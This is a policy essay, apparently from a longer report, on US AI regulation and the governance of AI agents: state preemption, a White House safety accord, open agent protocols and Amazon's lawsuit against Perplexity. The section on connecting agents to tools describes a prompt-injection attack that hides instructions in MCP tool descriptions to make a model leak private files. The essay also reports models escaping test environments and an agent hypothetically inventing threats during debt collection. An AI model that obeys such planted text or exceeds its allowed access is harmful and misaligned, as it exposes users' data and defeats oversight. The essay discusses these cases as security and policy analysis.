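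In its National Policy Framework for AI, the White House (2026) asked Congress for one national policy to replace many state laws. It opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and wanted to stop states from punishing developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models.

GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates* compares these proposals with Section 230. Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, says that both shield companies, but in different ways. Section 230 stops private lawsuits over users' posts, while the new framework would stop government agencies from dictating content. But the closer parallel to Section 230 is surely the proposed protection for developers when a third party breaks the law.

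That protection makes sense for a chatbot. If a user asks for help with a fraudulent letter and then mails it, the user has committed the fraud. With an agent, it is less clear who the third party is. Suppose an owner asks an agent to collect a debt, and the agent invents a threat of arrest. The owner didn't ask for the threat, so there may be no unlawful third party. The proposal doesn't settle who pays in that case.

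### The argument in steps

The case draws on think tanks and trade groups as well as politicians. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has long argued for "permissionless innovation," in which people may try new technologies by default. He wants Congress to impose a "learning period" before states regulate AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objects to a patchwork of state rules. These arguments build on one another, and several rely on claims from the 1990s.

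| Step | 1990s claim it relies on |
|---|---|
| Light rules let America build the leading internet companies | Growth claim |
| AI changes too fast for rules written now to fit it | Growth claim |
| Slow progress has victims, such as stroke patients who miss out on AI diagnosis | Growth claim |
| Ordinary law already covers fraud, discrimination and carelessness | None: it needs the enforcement claim to be false |
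| Companies will make AI safe because customers avoid products they don't trust | Self-regulation and exit claims |
| Fifty sets of state rules hurt start-ups most, so Congress should replace them | Dispersion claim |
| If American companies slow down, Chinese ones will lead | None |

Opponents usually give the third step too little attention. The public rarely hears about a patient whom a delayed product would have saved, so politicians tend to undercount that harm. The missing apps that Janßen and colleagues describe are the same kind of loss.

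Barlow thought governments couldn't apply their laws online, but the fourth step in today's argument for light rules relies on them doing so. The argument is good for companies that sell subscriptions, because courts can reach those companies. However, preemption could remove the state rules, such as logging duties, that give courts their evidence.

Nobody in the 1990s needed the last step, about competition with China, because America had no serious rival on the internet. Cruz told the same conferences that if China wins, AI will become "a tool for global surveillance and control." This argument may sway more votes in Congress than any other, but it doesn't always favor light rules. Kraus notes that a proposed law requiring location trackers in advanced chips would add a regulation in order to keep China behind. China also makes companies register public chatbots with the government, yet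 Cruz still worries that it could win.

Hardly any of these texts are about agents. Cruz's release on the SANDBOX Act never mentions them, and the Action Plan and the legislative framework treat AI as one subject. R Street published a paper on agents in 2025, but it was mainly about cybersecurity. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models, asked the public for advice on securing agents. The innovation-first case for agents is therefore mostly inferred from the case for AI in general.

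This is a bigger gap than it sounds, because the argument about customers fails when an agent's costs fall on strangers.

### Preemption, four times

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Cruz voted with the majority. Later that year supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again.

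In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on court rulings and on how much states want the money.

A House draft in June 2026 proposed a shorter preemption of three years, but Congress has extended temporary pauses before. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, a law that Cruz and his allies count as part of Clinton's light touch. Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016. In 2004 it barred federal regulators for eight years from writing most safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft. After several extensions, that pause now runs to 2028.

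Neither pause did obvious damage, and cheap internet access was a reasonable goal. But in both cases an industry grew used to the exemption, and Congress found it easier to renew it than to decide on a replacement. Apart from the collection of children's data, every harm examined earlier went at least five years without a binding rule. A three-year pause on state AI laws would therefore probably expire, or need renewing, before a federal rule was ready.

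### What is already binding

California has done the most among the states. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks and take reasonable care. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report led to a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025.

Senate Bill 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may not mislead the public about whether they follow their plans. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

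A less famous California law may matter more for agents. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system caused the harm on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

The European Union went further with its AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act doesn't mention AI agents, but it covers the models inside them. It also requires every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, so the EU and Cruz agree on sandboxes.

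Even the Trump administration has intervened in AI development. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House in May as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the strongest models, after Anthropic withheld Mythos because the model was skilled at finding security flaws. In June an executive order set up a voluntary process for the government to examine such models early. The law firm Skadden's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), presents the order as continuing the Biden administration's 2023 deal, in which leading developers promised to test their systems before release.

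The administration finished the details in early August but reportedly declined to publish them, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release them. In the 1990s the White House published its plan for self-regulation and invited comment. Withholding the details this time makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the arrangement works.

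### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed California's law, the heads of six companies had lunch with Trump and signed a two-page agreement. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Trump also signed it and posted it on his social network. The companies' promises are in a text titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

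The agreement came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models got out of test environments or into other organizations' systems. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
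2. **An internal team.** A separate group inside the company checks that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the first three groups and make sure the company fixes what they find.

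The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices. On legislation, the text reads: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories commit to the checks whether or not they become law.

News reports differ on how firm the Accord's wording is. webindia123's clause-by-clause wire report, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), describes the layers as mandatory. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) uses "should" and notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. This makes little practical difference because the Accord has no penalty, no deadline and nobody to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

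Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start," while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump compared the document to a constitution, but a constitution usually limits the people in power, and the Accord's signatories can drop it whenever they like.

### The Accord beside the 1997 Framework

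The Accord is much shorter than the Clinton administration's Framework and covers less ground, but both rely on companies to govern themselves.

| | 1997 Framework | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The private sector | Each company, for its own technology |
| Who is covered | Online business in general | Six companies that signed |
| What companies do | Write their own privacy rules and enforce them | Run four layers of checks |
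| Who checks | Industry programs, such as privacy seals | The company's own staff, directors and chosen auditor |
| Who writes standards | Industry, without government interference | The companies, in regular meetings |
| If it fails | The government will reconsider | Nothing stated; laws "may make sense" over time |
| What government does | Protects competition, privacy and property, and prevents fraud | Nothing stated |
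| International rules | The same principles everywhere | Nothing stated |

The Accord is better in one way than the White House's 1997 approach, which left companies to decide what self-regulation meant. Many of them posted a privacy statement and did nothing more. The Accord names an outside auditor and makes a committee of directors responsible, so a company that does nothing will find it harder to pretend otherwise.

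The Accord is weaker on what happens if self-governance fails. The Clinton administration threatened to act if companies failed to protect privacy, and that threat probably explains some of the progress the FTC measured by 2000. The Accord mentions only that legislation might make sense one day, and doesn't present it as a consequence of failure.

A subtler problem with the third layer is that the auditor judges whether the controls "are operating as intended," but the company decides what is intended. A company with weak controls that work as designed would pass. The FTC's order against TRUSTe had the same limit. Cofone (2026) makes a broader complaint in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, that providers increasingly set the standards used to measure their own systems.

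TRUSTe is also a warning about auditors who depend on their clients for money. Each company will hire and pay its own auditor, and an auditor that embarrasses a client may lose the contract. Financial auditors face this problem too, but they can lose their license, and securities law makes false accounts a crime. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its audit, so outsiders can't check the auditor's work.

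Browser makers solved a similar problem by refusing to accept certificates from careless authorities. Nvidia is the signatory most like a browser maker, because its chips are hard to replace. It could refuse to sell to a company that ignored its auditors. But the Accord doesn't ask it to, and Nvidia, like TRUSTe but unlike Google, would lose a customer by doing so.

The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce some of these promises, because a company that publicly promises four layers of checks and doesn't run them may be deceiving its customers. New Mexico won against Meta partly by using Meta's own statements. Vague promises make weak cases, however. TRUSTe got into trouble because it had promised annual checks and someone could count the ones it missed, but a promise to be "robust" can't be checked that way.

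Companies' record on their past promises to the White House gives some idea of what to expect. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public conduct matched the voluntary commitments they had made since 2023. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was only 17%. The companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, so the low scores don't prove that they broke their word, but few outsiders will be reassured by promises they can't check.

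*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The libertarian case for the Accord is stronger than its critics acknowledge. Six rivals agreed on a common structure less than two months after Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing an incident, much faster than Congress or the EU acted on any of the internet harms examined earlier. They can also revise it at their next meeting, without going through a legislature as they would to change a law.

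The public is less trusting. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Within a week he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

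On the day of the Accord, a senator also objected to mandatory access, which would have required developers to show the government their models before release. Early access therefore still depends on the developers' consent.

### Developers who want binding rules

Some of the companies that signed have asked for more than voluntary promises. OpenAI argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that choices about the most advanced AI should go through democratic processes, and that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. Anthropic backed California's Senate Bill 53 before Newsom signed it. In June 2025 Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and asked Congress for a national transparency standard.

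A company can have an honest reason to want a rule that binds everybody, and the same reason applied to junk on Usenet. A developer that spends two months on safety tests loses ground to one that skips them, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A rule that binds everybody removes that disadvantage. Basu's account of the week suggests how strong the competitive pressure is. Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

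Large companies also have a self-interested reason to support regulation, because they can afford lawyers and auditors, and rules that small rivals can't afford to follow help keep those rivals small. The fall in European investment after the GDPR hit young companies hardest. Developers also care which government writes the rules, and in 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Still, motives don't decide whether a rule is good, and California's $500 million threshold removes most of this objection by exempting start-ups from the heaviest duties.

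### After the November elections

The innovation-first side lost ground in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. In January, Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee and his control over which AI bills advance.

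Strict laws won't necessarily follow. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Democrats also have no common plan, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over some of their committees' work.

The same arithmetic makes preemption alone nearly impossible, so the obvious bargain is a national standard that replaces state laws. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress, rather than the states, must act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Who gained from such a bargain would depend on its details. Copying California's reporting duty into federal law would add little burden for the companies. A national standard that only promised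 to study the subject would leave the public with less protection than Californians have now.

States may act first anyway. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states, and they won attorney general offices in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, among others. If these states pass their own AI laws, the patchwork that CCIA fears will be much closer to reality, and large companies may want a federal law badly enough to accept a strict one.

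### The opposite lesson from the same history

In 2026, Jovan Kurbalija and Luca Belli, two specialists in internet governance, drew the opposite lesson from the internet's history. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by the academics who advised Newsom, had already done so. It uses the early internet to show how long early design choices last, and the slow repair of email is a fair example. The report concludes that the chance to set sensible rules for AI won't last forever.

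The academics' recommendations are mild. They want developers to disclose how they test their models, report serious incidents, let outside researchers examine systems without fear of being sued, and protect whistleblowers. The report also describes how tobacco companies kept their own research on smoking from the public. A government that waits for proof of harm may wait a long time if companies have that proof and don't share it.

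Tom Marlow, a managing director at the security company Dark Wolf Solutions, made a similar point in the GovCIO article that compared the White House's plans with the early internet. He said that the internet and software were not secure at first and that people realized this only later, so AI must be secure from the start. He also wants American companies to move fast, which suggests that this view isn't held only by critics of the industry.

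The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) accepts voluntary rules as a starting point but warns that, without a plan to turn them into law, they could lead to a decade of commitments with no accountability. The American precedent is online privacy, which still has no general federal law.

Advocates of the innovation-first approach make a serious argument that rules are also hard to undo. The 1998 pause on internet taxes became permanent, and the EU's cookie rule led many Europeans to click through consent banners without reading them. A regulator in 1982 would have had to guess which security measures to require before anyone knew which network would win. A demanding standard might have stopped TCP/IP from spreading and produced a safer network that few people used.

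That reply is strong against rules about design, such as a law that fixes how agents must prove their identity before anyone has tried several ways of doing it. It is much weaker against the duties the California academics recommended. A developer that has to report an incident within 15 days can still build its agent however it likes, and if the reports prove useless, a legislature can drop the duty without engineers having to rewrite a protocol. The main burden is paperwork, which large developers can handle. Advocates of a learning period have a particular reason to want the reports, because it is hard to see what anyone would learn without them.

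## 2024 to 2026: open protocols and gatekeepers for agents

Since late 2024, companies have been working out for themselves how agents should connect to websites, pay for things and prove who sent them. No legislature has decided these questions, and companies have mostly answered them by publishing open protocols, as the internet's engineers did. Gatekeepers can still emerge, as they did in email, where the protocol is open but a few large providers decide whose mail gets through.

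### Connecting agents to tools

An agent that manages someone's calendar needs a way to reach the calendar. If ten agents each needed a separate connection to each of a thousand services, developers would have to build 10,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each agent and each service has to support the protocol only once, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. By April 2025, Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Google, had both said they would support it.

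Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment to Thursday. The calendar company runs a program called an MCP server. The agent's software connects to the server and gets a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in plain English and the details it needs, such as a date. The software passes the list to the model, which picks the tool for moving events and fills in Thursday's date. The software then sends this request to the server, which changes the calendar and returns a confirmation.

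The plain-English descriptions make MCP easy to use, but attackers can exploit them. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a server's author could hide instructions in a description, such as telling the model to read the user's private files and include them in the request. The attack is possible because a language model, unlike an ordinary program, may act on any text it reads.

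### Checks that came after launch

The first version of Anthropic's protocol had no standard way for a server to check who was connecting to it over the internet. Anthropic added one in March 2025, using OAuth, a web standard that lets one service use a person's account at another. The user logs in on the calendar company's own page, so the agent never handles the password, and approves the agent's request. The company then gives the agent a token, a string of characters that works only for what the user approved and that the company can cancel.

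Four months is quick compared with the 24 years email went without SPF. But server owners can still leave the check out, and many did. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet. It tested 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a login. That October, Astrix Security examined about 5,200 servers with public code and found that 53% relied on long-lived keys, which work for anyone who copies them, and 8.5% used OAuth.

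Both companies sell security products, and some of these servers were probably experiments that gave access to nothing valuable. Still, adoption of the fix seems to be lagging, as it did with email.

Some add-ons were malicious from the start or became so. In September 2025 Koi Security reported on an unofficial package that let agents send email through the email service Postmark. After fifteen harmless versions, the package's author added a line that secretly copied every email to an outside address. In February 2026 Koi examined 2,857 add-ons for OpenClaw, a free personal agent that people run on their own computers, and judged 341 of them (about 12%) malicious. The add-ons came from an open directory where almost anyone could publish.

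OpenClaw's developers responded by sending new add-ons to a virus-scanning service. Someone has to check add-ons, and as with spam filtering, the checking costs less per user for whoever has the most users. The need for security can therefore lead people to a few trusted directories even if the underlying protocol stays open.

### Messages and payments

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents from different makers communicate. Each agent has a "card," a file on the web that lists what the agent can do and how to log in to it. A traveler's agent could read the card of an airline's agent, send it a task, and receive updates until the airline's agent finishes or needs more information. The protocol included login methods at launch, and a new version a few months later let an agent's owner sign the card so that others could detect a fake.

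Payments are harder because shops and banks have long assumed that the cardholder clicked "buy." Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the click with signed records called mandates. A user might sign a mandate to buy two concert tickets for under $200 each when they go on sale. If the agent buys four, the bank can check the purchase against the mandate.

With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website replies to a request with a price. The agent's software pays in digital currency and repeats the request with proof of payment. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses cryptography to verify agents that make payments, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*.

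| Protocol | Launched by | Purpose | Checks on who is asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic, 2024 | Connects agents to tools | Added after four months, and optional |
| A2A | Google, 2025 | Lets agents send each other tasks | Login methods at launch, signed cards later |
| AP2 | Google, 2025 | Records what the user approved | Built in, since this is its purpose |
| x402 | Coinbase, 2025 | Lets software pay a website directly | Proves payment, but not who is paying |
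| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, 2025 | Lets shops recognize approved agents | Built in, since this is its purpose |

The payment protocols had better safeguards from the start than MCP did, probably because a bank or card network loses money when a stranger pays with someone else's card.

### Who controls the protocols

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, in June 2025. By April 2026, more than 150 organizations supported the protocol, according to a foundation count cited in shuji-bonji's *Agent Identity*. An organization can support a protocol without using it much, so the count is weak evidence of traffic.

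In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had just set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Companies pay to join. The top-tier members at launch were Amazon, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their board controls the budget, while MCP's existing maintainers still make the technical decisions.

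The foundation makes it much harder for Anthropic to change MCP to hurt a rival, as AOL did when it blocked Microsoft's chat program. Anyone can propose a change to MCP, as they can at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but the companies that pay for the foundation also sell many of the models, agents and services that use the protocol.

The payment protocols began as competing designs with no common owner. That may be reasonable for now, since nobody knows which will work best. But a small shop can't easily support them all, and if it waits for one to become standard, the card networks and the largest agent makers will probably choose for it.

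An open protocol also doesn't require anyone to let an agent in. Amazon helps fund MCP, but it has spent more than a year trying to keep other companies' agents out of its store.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent. A user might tell it to find and buy a phone charger on Amazon. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The browser on the user's own computer loads the pages.

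In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of breaking a promise to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies agreed on terms. Amazon had put up a technical barrier on August 19. Perplexity got around it with a software update within 24 hours, according to Amazon's November 4 complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

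Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its agent as a person using Google Chrome. It also said that Comet had security holes that put customers' data at risk, and that the agent's page views counted as ad views, which Amazon had to pay to filter out. These complaints rested on a claim about property, that the owner of a store may decide who comes in.

Perplexity replied that Comet was the customer's authorized representative and that Amazon wanted to control how people shop. Amazon does have a financial reason to want that control. It earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that goes straight to a suitable charger skips the sponsored ones.

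In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer still takes Amazon's security concerns seriously, noting that Cloudflare had separately documented Perplexity's use of "stealth" techniques to access sites that block bots. Cloudflare sells bot-blocking services, but its finding is consistent with what Amazon described.

### The hacking law

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 law used to convict Robert Morris for his worm, and a similar California law. The federal act forbids accessing a computer "without authorization." The user had authorized Comet but Amazon had not, so the case depended on whose authorization counted.

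There was a precedent in a 2016 Ninth Circuit case, in which Facebook users had given their passwords to another company, Power Ventures. According to Mondaq's summary, the court ruled that a platform can revoke an outsider's access even if users have shared their logins, and that an outsider who keeps accessing the platform after a warning letter breaks the law.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ruled for Amazon on similar grounds. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon," according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected areas and destroy its copies of Amazon's data while the case continued. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on March 17, the day it was due to start,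 as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The judges reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon, because only the browser on the user's computer contacted Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the agent. They also reasoned that the agent couldn't be accessing Amazon on Perplexity's behalf, because the law covers people and the agent is a tool, however advanced.

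The judges also noted that the act is a criminal law, so courts should resolve doubts in favor of the accused. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, Perplexity's customers might be criminals for helping. Amazon again asked the court to block Perplexity, and on September 10 the court refused, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

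*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomes the ruling but stresses that the judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, including for careless or wrongful conduct.

Legal risk also depends on where the browser runs. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, advises agent makers to avoid connecting their own computers directly to other companies' websites. OpenAI's Dots operate websites from a computer in the cloud, so OpenAI may not get the same protection. Two agents could buy the same charger with the same customer's permission and have different legal risks because their browsers run on different computers.

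### Amazon turns to its terms of use

The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its user terms of service. Amazon acted on this within two weeks of its September defeat, blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, from September 20 and filing an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Both moves rely on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

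Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Amazon also compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

The comparison is fair, but Amazon hasn't always met that standard itself. Its "Buy for Me" feature purchases goods from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. In January 2026 some small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon told them they could opt out by email.

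Moving from hacking law to contract law puts customers at risk. They are the ones who accepted Amazon's conditions, which few of them will have read, and Amazon could close their accounts. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer. If websites can enforce any barrier they write into their terms, people could break a contract by doing everyday things online. But websites need some power to keep out attackers, though they will claim more than they need.

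### On whose behalf, and where

Chaffer, a law student at McGill University, suggests treating the dispute as two questions. The user's delegation should determine whom an agent acts for, and the website's permission should determine where it may act. On this view, Perplexity was right that Comet could represent its users, and Amazon was right that this didn't entitle Comet to enter the store. Chaffer says Amazon was also right to insist that agents identify themselves, and proposes credentials that work on every site, so that no single platform decides which agents count as legitimate.

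His distinction clears up a confusion in the lawsuit, but it still lets the website decide which agents to admit. Even if an agent proved who it is and whom it serves, Amazon could admit only its own agents. Honest identification also makes an agent easier to block, which gives its maker a reason to disguise it. The effect of an identification rule therefore depends on whether websites need a reason to refuse an agent.

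| | Websites may refuse any agent | Websites need a reason, such as fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Agents must identify themselves | Large sites can admit only their own agents | Users can choose an agent, and sites can trace abuse |
| Agents may hide | Makers disguise agents and sites hunt for them | Sites can't tell abuse from ordinary shopping |

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began in the bottom left of the table. Amazon is asking for the top left, which would end the disguises but give large websites the power over agents that Apple has over apps. The top right seems best for users, but somebody would have to judge the websites' reasons, and no American agency has that job. Chaffer recognizes this risk of unequal access between agents and wants open standards to prevent it. But MCP's history shows that a company can adopt an open standard and still refuse to let a rival use its service.

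### What an agent should carry

In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency whose computer security advice is mostly voluntary for companies, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026). The paper asked the public how organizations should identify agents, authenticate them and withdraw their permissions. NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, draws on the answers. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

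NIST's main complaint in August was that people share their passwords with agents, so nobody can prove afterward whether the customer or the agent made a transfer. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to the person or system that runs it, much like an employee badge that opens only the doors its holder needs and stops working when they leave.

NIST also wants permissions to be narrow and short-lived. An agent with a permanent key to a company's files can do damage long after it finishes its job, and so can a thief who copies the key. Standards for short-lived tokens already exist, including OAuth extensions that tie a token to one holder or one transaction.

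Asking the user to approve each step is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because someone who gets forty requests a day learns to approve them without reading. NIST compares step-by-step approval with an attack in which thieves flood a person's phone with login requests until the person taps "allow."

These methods suit a company that runs its own agents. Shoppers are harder to protect, because a shop doesn't control its customers' agents and may not be able to tell them from people. NIST says that standards groups are still at an early stage on this problem, and that people will keep sharing passwords until the safe method is also easy. Amazon could help by offering customers a separate, limited login for agents, but it has little reason to while it wants to keep other companies' agents out.

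An IETF group is working on a method similar to the cryptographic signatures used in email. An agent's maker signs each request to a website, and the website checks the signature against a key the maker has published. The signature can prove that a request came from OpenAI's agent, for instance, but not which customer sent it or what the customer allowed. Komaitis and Chowdhury point to a separate proposal that would link an agent's identity, its permissions and each handover from one agent to another. Anyone can submit such a draft, and most never become standards.

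### A complete record and nobody to blame

Handovers matter because agents can pass work to one another. Suppose a traveler gives an agent $800 for a conference trip. The agent asks a booking company's agent to book a hotel for up to $300. The second agent asks a third company's agent to find a deal, and the third agent reserves a nonrefundable room for the wrong week at $280.

Good engineering could make every step visible. An OAuth extension from 2020 lets a token name the user, the agent now acting, and the agents before it. Under the standard, though, services are supposed to consider only the user and the current agent when they decide whether to allow a request, and the earlier names are just for information. The spending limit also works, since $280 is less than $300, but it can't detect a misunderstanding about dates.

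So the traveler has a complete record and has still lost $280. As Komaitis and Chowdhury write, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice." The hotel sold the room that someone ordered. The company behind the deal-finding agent has no contract with the traveler. The booking company may blame the instructions it received, and the maker of the traveler's own agent has probably capped its liability in its terms.

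Komaitis and Chowdhury answer that people and organizations remain responsible for the goals they set, the permissions they give and the systems they deploy. They want standards that keep an agent visibly linked to a person and let that person withdraw its authority. This principle is sound, but it doesn't yet settle who pays for the hotel room, because all three companies deployed a system and the traveler set the goal. They see the difficulty, since they also ask who will divide the responsibility when the parties are powerful companies.

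A simple rule would make the company the traveler hired responsible for everyone it brings in, as a building contractor is usually responsible for the electrician. The traveler could then claim the $280 from that company, which could use the record to help recover the money from the others. Neither MCP nor A2A includes such a rule, so it would have to come from a contract, a court or a legislature.

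### Who makes the agents

The market for AI models is already concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models that people can pay to use. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,770, which counts as highly concentrated.

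But the leader had changed within two years. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had 50% of that market in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%. This market looks more like cloud computing than search, because a business can often switch models by changing a few lines of code and testing the results, and customers gain little directly when others choose the same model.

Personal agents could be harder to leave. Muse grew quickly, helped by the billions of people who already use Meta's other services, while a start-up would have to find its customers one by one. An agent also becomes more useful as it learns its owner's habits, so leaving means training a new one. In March 2026 Anthropic made it easier to bring over what another company's chatbot had remembered. Users ask the old chatbot to write it down, then paste the answer into Claude. This helps people who want to leave, but it doesn't transfer saved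 logins, permissions or standing assignments.

### The case that entry stays cheap

People who expect agents to stay competitive can point to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier it had put the gap at about a year. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk that fast, but even a model a year behind the best may be good enough for booking a table.

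Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in late 2025 as a personal project, without needing anyone's approval. It works with whichever model the user prefers, and within a few months it was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. This is the kind of easy entry that Barlow and the White House had promised for the internet.

In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI and said that a foundation would look after OpenClaw. Large companies have often absorbed their challengers, as Facebook did when it bought Instagram, but OpenAI hired the founder without buying the software, which anyone can still copy and improve.

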